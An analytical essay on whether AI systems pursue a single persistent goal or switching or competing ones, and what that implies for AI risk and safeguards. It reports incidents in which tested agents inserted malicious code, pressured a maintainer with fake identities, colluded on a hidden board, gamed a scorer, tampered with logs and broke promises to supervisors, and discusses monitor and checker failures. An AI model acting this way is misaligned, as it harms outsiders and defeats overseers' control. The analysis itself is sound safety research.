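If Wentworth and Lorell are right, training that rewards efficiency should tend to merge subagents, whereas on Petersen's account nothing forces them to merge. Neither argument establishes what happens inside real networks, but both suggest a test. Researchers could give a model one of two options and offer to swap it for the other plus a small bonus, then repeat the test starting with the other option. An indifferent model should accept both swaps, while a model with incomplete preferences should refuse both. A model that simply dislikes change would also refuse both, but it would tend to refuse swaps that serve both goals as well.

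### A proposed two-need test for a language model agent

The following experiment is a proposal and has no results. It adapts the mouse study to an open-weight language model that manages a simulated research station whose stores of fuel and medicine are shrinking. Each round begins with the level of both stores, followed by a neutral passage that is the same in every session. The model then receives an offer or, in a third of rounds, an unrelated question. An offer consists of five lettered crates, ranging from all fuel to all medicine, in random order so that the model can't settle on a letter in advance. The researchers record the model's choice and the probability it assigned to each crate.

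The researchers would begin with sessions in which only fuel is short, only medicine is short, or neither is. They would subtract the average activity when neither is short from the activity under each shortage, which would give a separate pattern for each need. When both are short, they could then measure the two patterns independently in every round, avoiding the ambiguity of the goal dimension.

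The medicine pattern might reflect only the number in the status report. As a control, the model would read the same reports in sessions where another agent is responsible for the stores. If the pattern reflects a goal, it should be stronger when the model itself has to act. The researchers would also look only at rounds in which the model went on to choose fuel, and check whether the medicine pattern still grew as medicine ran low, to avoid identifying the losing goal by elimination.

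The researchers would run three versions of each session: one with the true record of earlier choices, one with no record, and one with the choices reversed. Comparing them would show how much runs of the same choice come from copying. To test for path dependence, the researchers would bring the stores to the same levels from above and from below, then hold them there for 20 rounds. They would also repeat the task with a ship as the setting and the reports in a spreadsheet, to see whether the patterns for fuel and medicine still predicted and influenced choices.

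The researchers would weaken or strengthen the fuel pattern in small steps at every token of the neutral passage, and measure both the medicine pattern and the choice. As controls, they would push the model along random directions of the same size and along a direction from an unrelated decision. After each push, they would follow the model for several more rounds.

Another test would check whether a higher goal explains both patterns. The model would learn that everyone is leaving the station that night and that neither store matters any more. If it had wanted fuel and medicine only for the people there, both patterns should fade together. A learned attraction to either one should persist, just as an attraction to useless keys might persist in the model that *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested.

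Researchers should first try their methods on three agents they have built. The first would follow a single rule, to restock whichever store is lower. In the second, a hidden program would switch the instruction at random intervals between collecting only fuel and collecting only medicine. The third would combine two copies of the model with opposite instructions by averaging their log-probabilities for each word, so that both influence every choice. The analysts would receive the recordings without knowing which agent produced them. If they could not tell the three apart, there would be little reason to trust their verdict on an ordinary model.

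| Hypothesis | Results that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Persistent single goal state | Different histories lead to lasting differences in choice at the same store levels, or the model keeps collecting one supply after learning that neither matters |
| Switching | Both patterns are strong at the same token, weakening one strengthens the other, and mixed crates are likelier than with either need alone |
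| Simultaneous competition | The losing pattern falls to its level in the control sessions however low its store is, and weakening the winner does not strengthen it until the choice suddenly changes |

Finding neither pattern would count against any of the hypotheses only if the same method had predicted choices when only one store was short. The result could also depend on when the researchers look, as it would have in the Sokoban network. If both patterns appear early in the neutral passage but only one remains by the end, the competition between the model's goals has ended before the offer arrives, and a recording of only the last token would look like switching.

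## What the answer means for arguments about AI risk

If researchers could tell the hypotheses apart with such a test, the result would bear on one of the main arguments about AI risk, which is that a very capable AI could come to pursue a goal nobody intended and people might be unable to stop it. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) sets out a version of this argument to look for gaps in it. In outline, that version has four premises, which depend to different degrees on the AI acting as one agent.

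| Premise | Does it need a persistent single goal state? |
|---|---|
| Capable systems will pursue goals | No, because a system that switches between goals also pursues goals |
| Those goals will hold across contexts | Yes, or something that acts like one, such as subagents that always reach the same compromise |
| Some of the goals will conflict with human interests | No, because one harmful goal among several is enough |
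| Most goals reward gaining power and avoiding shutdown | Partly, because the goal has to last until the power is of use |

The conflict can arise without malice. In Grace's example, one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Both could get what they want, since everything could be a red cube, but they become rivals if there isn't enough energy for both projects. Money, computers and energy help with almost any goal, and a system can't achieve much once someone has switched it off.

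How long the goal lasts makes a large difference here. Grace points out that a person who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend that time gathering resources to invest in better chess. A system that switches goals often is in a similar position. The mice in the food and water experiment repeated a food choice with a probability of 0.93. At that rate, a system would keep the same goal through the next 20 choices only 23% of the time (0.93²⁰), so it would almost never finish a plan that took hundreds of steps.

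Switching between goals offers less protection if the same resources are useful for each goal. A system that pursued fuel one day and medicine the next would have a reason to save money on both days. Even a goal that lasts an hour gives the system a reason to avoid shutdown during that hour.

### Do coherence arguments show that capable systems have goals?

Coherence arguments are one traditional reason to expect goals in capable systems. Someone with cyclic preferences will pay a little for each swap and end up with what they had at the start, but with less money. The argument is that an agent that avoids all such losses must act as if it maximises a utility function, and that advanced AI would avoid them and so behave like a maximiser.

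Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that this has no bearing on whether a system is goal-directed. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, any history of behaviour is coherent under a utility function that ranks that history above all others. A lamp that blinks at random maximises a function that gives 1 to that exact sequence of blinks and 0 to every other. The lamp has no goals in the ordinary sense, so maximising some utility function can't be enough to make a system goal-directed. Splitting a network's output into subagents ran into the same problem, because a description that fits every system can't be used to distinguish between them.

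Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that the arguments still describe a pressure, because a system that notices it is losing out has a reason to become more consistent. By 2022 Grace was stressing how little anyone knew about how strong this pressure is or where it leads. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices a problem with how it ranks oranges and pears, and lowers the value it places on oranges to match pears. Its preferences still form a circle, because it now prefers bananas to oranges.

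Grace also distinguishes maximisers from "pseudo-agents", which push towards an outcome without taking every opportunity to bring it about. A thermostat is at one end of this range, and a system that buys a mining company to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit is at the other. A system made of a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north" is somewhere in the middle. It could keep a house tidy without ever looking for a new way to tidy it. Customers would rather have a predictable assistant than one that pursues their instructions by any means. If Grace is right, commercial pressure favours goal-directed behaviour up to a point and then works against it.

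This weakens the premise that a system's goals hold across contexts more than it weakens the premise that systems pursue goals at all. Language model agents already carry out long tasks, and a system that finds new ways around obstacles is poorly described as just following rules. But a system can be inventive within a task without having any goal that lasts beyond it.

### Errors that differ from run to run

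In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein (2023) gave the name "supercoherence" to the assumption that a superintelligent AI would consistently pursue one goal. People seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet their aims change and they often undermine their own plans. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, set out to measure whether AI models fail in the same way. They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

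error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much its results differ between attempts at the same task. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and close to 1 if its results scatter around the correct result.

Suppose a model writes a piece of code 30 times, and 21 of the versions pass a certain check. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.7. The squared bias is 0.3², or 0.09, and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. The total error is their sum, 0.30, and the error-incoherence is 0.21 ÷ 0.30, or 0.7.

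Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software problems from SWE-bench, and questions about safety topics, such as whether the model would accept changes to its own aims. On all of these tasks, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned longer or took more actions.

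Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain this. To control for that, the researchers also split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half had clearly higher error-incoherence, although its accuracy was about the same. This is good evidence that longer reasoning goes with inconsistency, but it doesn't show that thinking for longer causes the inconsistency. A long chain of reasoning may simply make more of the wrong options look plausible.

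The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but stayed about as inconsistent, or became slightly more so, on the hardest ones. Transformers with 47,000 to 5 million parameters were also trained on an artificial task, copying a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger ones reduced their bias much faster than their variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. The paper also includes Sohl-Dickstein's earlier survey, in which five people ranked 60 models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The ones that seemed more intelligent also seemed less coherent.

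Hägele and colleagues infer that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post by the blogger RobertM, disputes this. A model with a bias of 0.000001 and a variance of 0.001 has an error-incoherence of almost 1, although it hardly ever goes wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly coherent by the same measure. RobertM also found the evidence on model size weaker than the abstract suggested. In the Gemma 3 models, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions. The small transformers missed the target because they lacked the ability to reach it, not because they were aiming at something else.

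One of the researchers replied in the comments that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more exact name for what they had measured, and that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" throughout. It also acknowledges that the method needs a known correct answer, so researchers can't use it to look for hidden goals.

A more basic limitation is that high error-incoherence can come from noise or from switching between two well-organised goals, so it doesn't show whether a model acts as one agent or many. Suppose a model does its job properly in nine runs out of ten and carries out the same harmful plan in the tenth. If each run counts as a success or a failure, the error-incoherence is 0.9. By this measure the model is a hot mess, even though every harmful run might be carefully planned and directed at the same end. Low error-incoherence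 isn't evidence of a goal, since a model that always gives the wrong date for a battle may only be misinformed.

### Why fragmented systems can still be dangerous

Inconsistency in an AI system is reassuring only if it stops the system from finishing harmful plans. An inconsistent system can still cause a serious accident without aiming to cause one. In a blog post about their study, Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Capability can also grow while coherence falls. A reader of RobertM's post gives the example of Google, which is probably less coherent than when it had ten employees but can do far more.

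A harmful character may also need only one opportunity to do damage. If such a character appeared in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, it would appear 100 times a day on a service with 10 million daily conversations. Most of these appearances would cause no harm, but an agent with internet access can do damage in a single run. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also make such characters much more common.

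Tests at the UK government's AI Security Institute showed how much conduct can vary. In July 2026, the institute was measuring hacking skills with internet access on and some safety filters off. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*, reports that the institute reviewed 122 runs by seven models and found actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of them. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, adds that agents created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the code. Most runs contained no such actions, but a single run affected someone outside the test.

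AISI examined the causes in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October. When its researchers replayed the scenario, Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when they asked it separately, it often judged that such an attack would be harmful.

All three hypotheses can account for this. A model with the single goal of completing its task might represent the attack as harmful and carry it out anyway. A model that switches might act as a careful assistant when answering an ethical question and as something else when given a hacking task. Under simultaneous competition, a process that worked against the attack would have been active during it but failed to prevent it. The researchers asked for the judgement separately, so it may not have been active during the attack. Probing for it during the attack would help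 distinguish switching from simultaneous competition. If a process working against the attack was present, strengthening it should reduce the attacks.

### When many agents act as one

Fragmentation is also less reassuring if a system's parts can cooperate. Nobody has observed the bargaining between subagents that Wentworth and Lorell expect, but separate copies of a model have been observed cooperating.

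In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined what the agents did. For the investigation, two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents, each supposedly isolated in its own sandbox, had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the report, writes that within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole evaluation. They then worked together for days on ways to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with its logs. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

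These copies behaved alike and also built on one another's results, so the group could pursue a project that outlasted any single agent's contribution. An observer would have predicted the next day's events better from the group's aims than from one agent's.

How the group arose is less clear. Each agent may have acquired the same goal in training, in which case the board only helped them pursue it. Or the posts on the board may have supplied the goal, as a conversation can supply a persona. If so, agents that never read the board should have behaved differently. Roughly 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, which suggests that the shared weights alone did not determine whether an agent joined. The incident also lasted about a week and involved one kind of task, so it is not evidence of a goal that would carry over to other work. Nor can we tell from the agents' messages whether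 a single goal or several competing ones directed each agent internally.

### Whether training unifies behaviour

The most serious objection to the argument from fragmentation is that it may apply only to today's models. Hägele and colleagues themselves expect bias to dominate if the training objective differs from what developers intended, because a more capable model will come closer to the objective it was trained on. A model can also learn to aim at the score itself. Almost every training task has a grader, an automated process that scores the model's output, so working out what the grader rewards is useful on nearly every task. Getting a high score could then become a single goal behind very different behaviours.

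Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this tendency in OpenAI's o3. They used checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) from a run that trained only for capability, with no safety training. Because an honest model and one that wants a high score behave alike as long as the grader rewards honesty, the researchers had to change what the model believed about its grader.

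Researchers made two copies of a model checkpoint and fine-tuned each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the first copy broke the promise more often than the second, the model was putting the grader's preferences above those of its developers.

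A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Changing the belief from honesty to finishing therefore multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. Before it had read any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about as often as when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, so it was probably already acting as if finishing was what counted.

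The researchers had to set two authorities against each other because, in earlier trials with only one, models assumed that whatever one party wanted, the others wanted too. They also checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party, and it identified the right party each time. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, o3's preference for the grader's favourite coding style over that of users or developers tended to grow during training. Comparisons that left out the grader changed less, which makes it unlikely that later checkpoints had just become more responsive to documents of any kind.

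These experiments measure behaviour, so they show that training can make a model's behaviour depend on one consideration, but not that a single internal state produces it. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, because a model might think about graders when it writes code but not when it chats, which would be switching. They also cite evidence from inside Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, where steering against a representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward during training. Repeating the steering experiment on tasks as different as coding, conversation and long-term planning would show whether one representation has the same effect in all of them.

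The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to reproduce it in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. One failed replication on a different model doesn't refute the result for o3, but it counts against the idea that any amount of such training is enough to produce the effect.

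Variety in training might be the deciding factor. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose training consists of 10,000 attempts. If they all take place in one environment, training can reinforce a habit that suits only that environment as often as a general strategy, up to 10,000 times. If the attempts are spread evenly over 100 environments, training can reinforce each local habit at most 100 times, but it can still reinforce the general strategy up to 10,000 times.

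*Physics of RL*, a blog post, reaches a similar result in a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be before it wins. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor each time. But training can spread a strategy only if it is already present. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes this point about traits in general, and shows that a trait can spread without earning reward if it tends to occur alongside actions that do.

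The unified goal can still be a good one. Doing what the user wants also works in most environments, and it earns the same reward as reward-seeking whenever the grader is accurate. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on realistic scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness. The model improved in areas the training had not covered and became harder to corrupt with adversarial personas, though two other models improved much less. But more varied training environments can't separate an honest model from a reward-seeking one if the reward-seeker correctly guesses what every grader will reward.

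A network could also behave uniformly and still have rival goals. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) proves that selection in a sandbox favours a policy that serves only the task, whatever objectives its designers built in, because selection acts only on what the agent does. A network with one goal would therefore earn the same reward as a network whose rival goals agree on every training task. The two networks might behave differently on the first task where the rival goals disagree. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, suggests describing models in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations that particular contexts activate and that training strengthens or weakens. On this view, training could make one pattern very influential and still leave many others in place.

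The case for unification is plausible, and for o3 it has experimental support. It makes present-day inconsistency a poor guide to systems with longer and more varied training, but it doesn't establish that such systems will have a single, persistent goal state.

### How the choice of safeguard changes

| Hypothesis | Where a safeguard should act | What good behaviour in a test is worth | How the safeguard could fail |
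|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent single goal state | On the goal, through training | A lot, unless the goal gives the model a reason to behave well when tested | Copies that monitor other copies share the same goal |
| Switching | On the state of each conversation | Little in contexts that the test left out | An unfamiliar situation brings out a state that nobody has looked for |
| Simultaneous competition | On the harmful process | Little if the harmful process was active but lost | New circumstances or further training tip the balance |

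A developer might use one copy of a model to check another's work. If the model switches between characters, and a harmful one arises independently in 1 run out of 100, the worker and checker would both have that character in 1 case out of 10,000. If every copy has the same harmful goal, the checker adds no protection. Even if the model switches, the two copies may not be independent, because the checker reads what the worker wrote, and that text could bring out the same character in the checker.

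Averaging several attempts has the same weakness. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, but bias did not change. In the coding example, averaging seven attempts would reduce the variance from 0.21 to 0.03 but leave the squared bias at 0.09. Averaging also helps little when an agent acts in the world, because the agent can't undo its first attempt and try again.

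Restarting is a good remedy for a state that arose during a conversation. Activation capping, which Lu and colleagues used to keep models near their default character, might prevent the state from arising. Neither is likely to help much against a goal in the weights that the default assistant also serves. Developers would have to change such a goal by further training, and they would need evidence from inside the network that the goal had changed, because a reward-seeking model might only learn which answers the new grader prefers.

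If a harmful tendency is a separate process, developers may be able to remove it. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, tested this on cheating. When a monitor caught a model cheating during training, they used that attempt to update only a set of parameters that they later deleted. This could prevent cheating, including kinds the monitor could not detect, and the model still learned the intended task. The experiments used small models and simple monitors. The method should work best if cheating and honest work depend on different parts of the network. If both serve one goal of scoring well, deletion might remove particular ways of cheating without removing that goal.

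In a group of agents, the connections between them matter as well as each agent's goals. Separating copies would break up a group that depended on shared messages, but copies with the same persistent goal could keep pursuing it separately. Developers could test which case applies before release by running the same agents with and without a shared channel and comparing the goals they pursue.

Limiting what an agent can reach helps whichever hypothesis is right. The agents at OpenAI would have found it much harder to coordinate without a way to exchange messages, and those at AISI could not have sent code to a real maintainer without access to the open internet.
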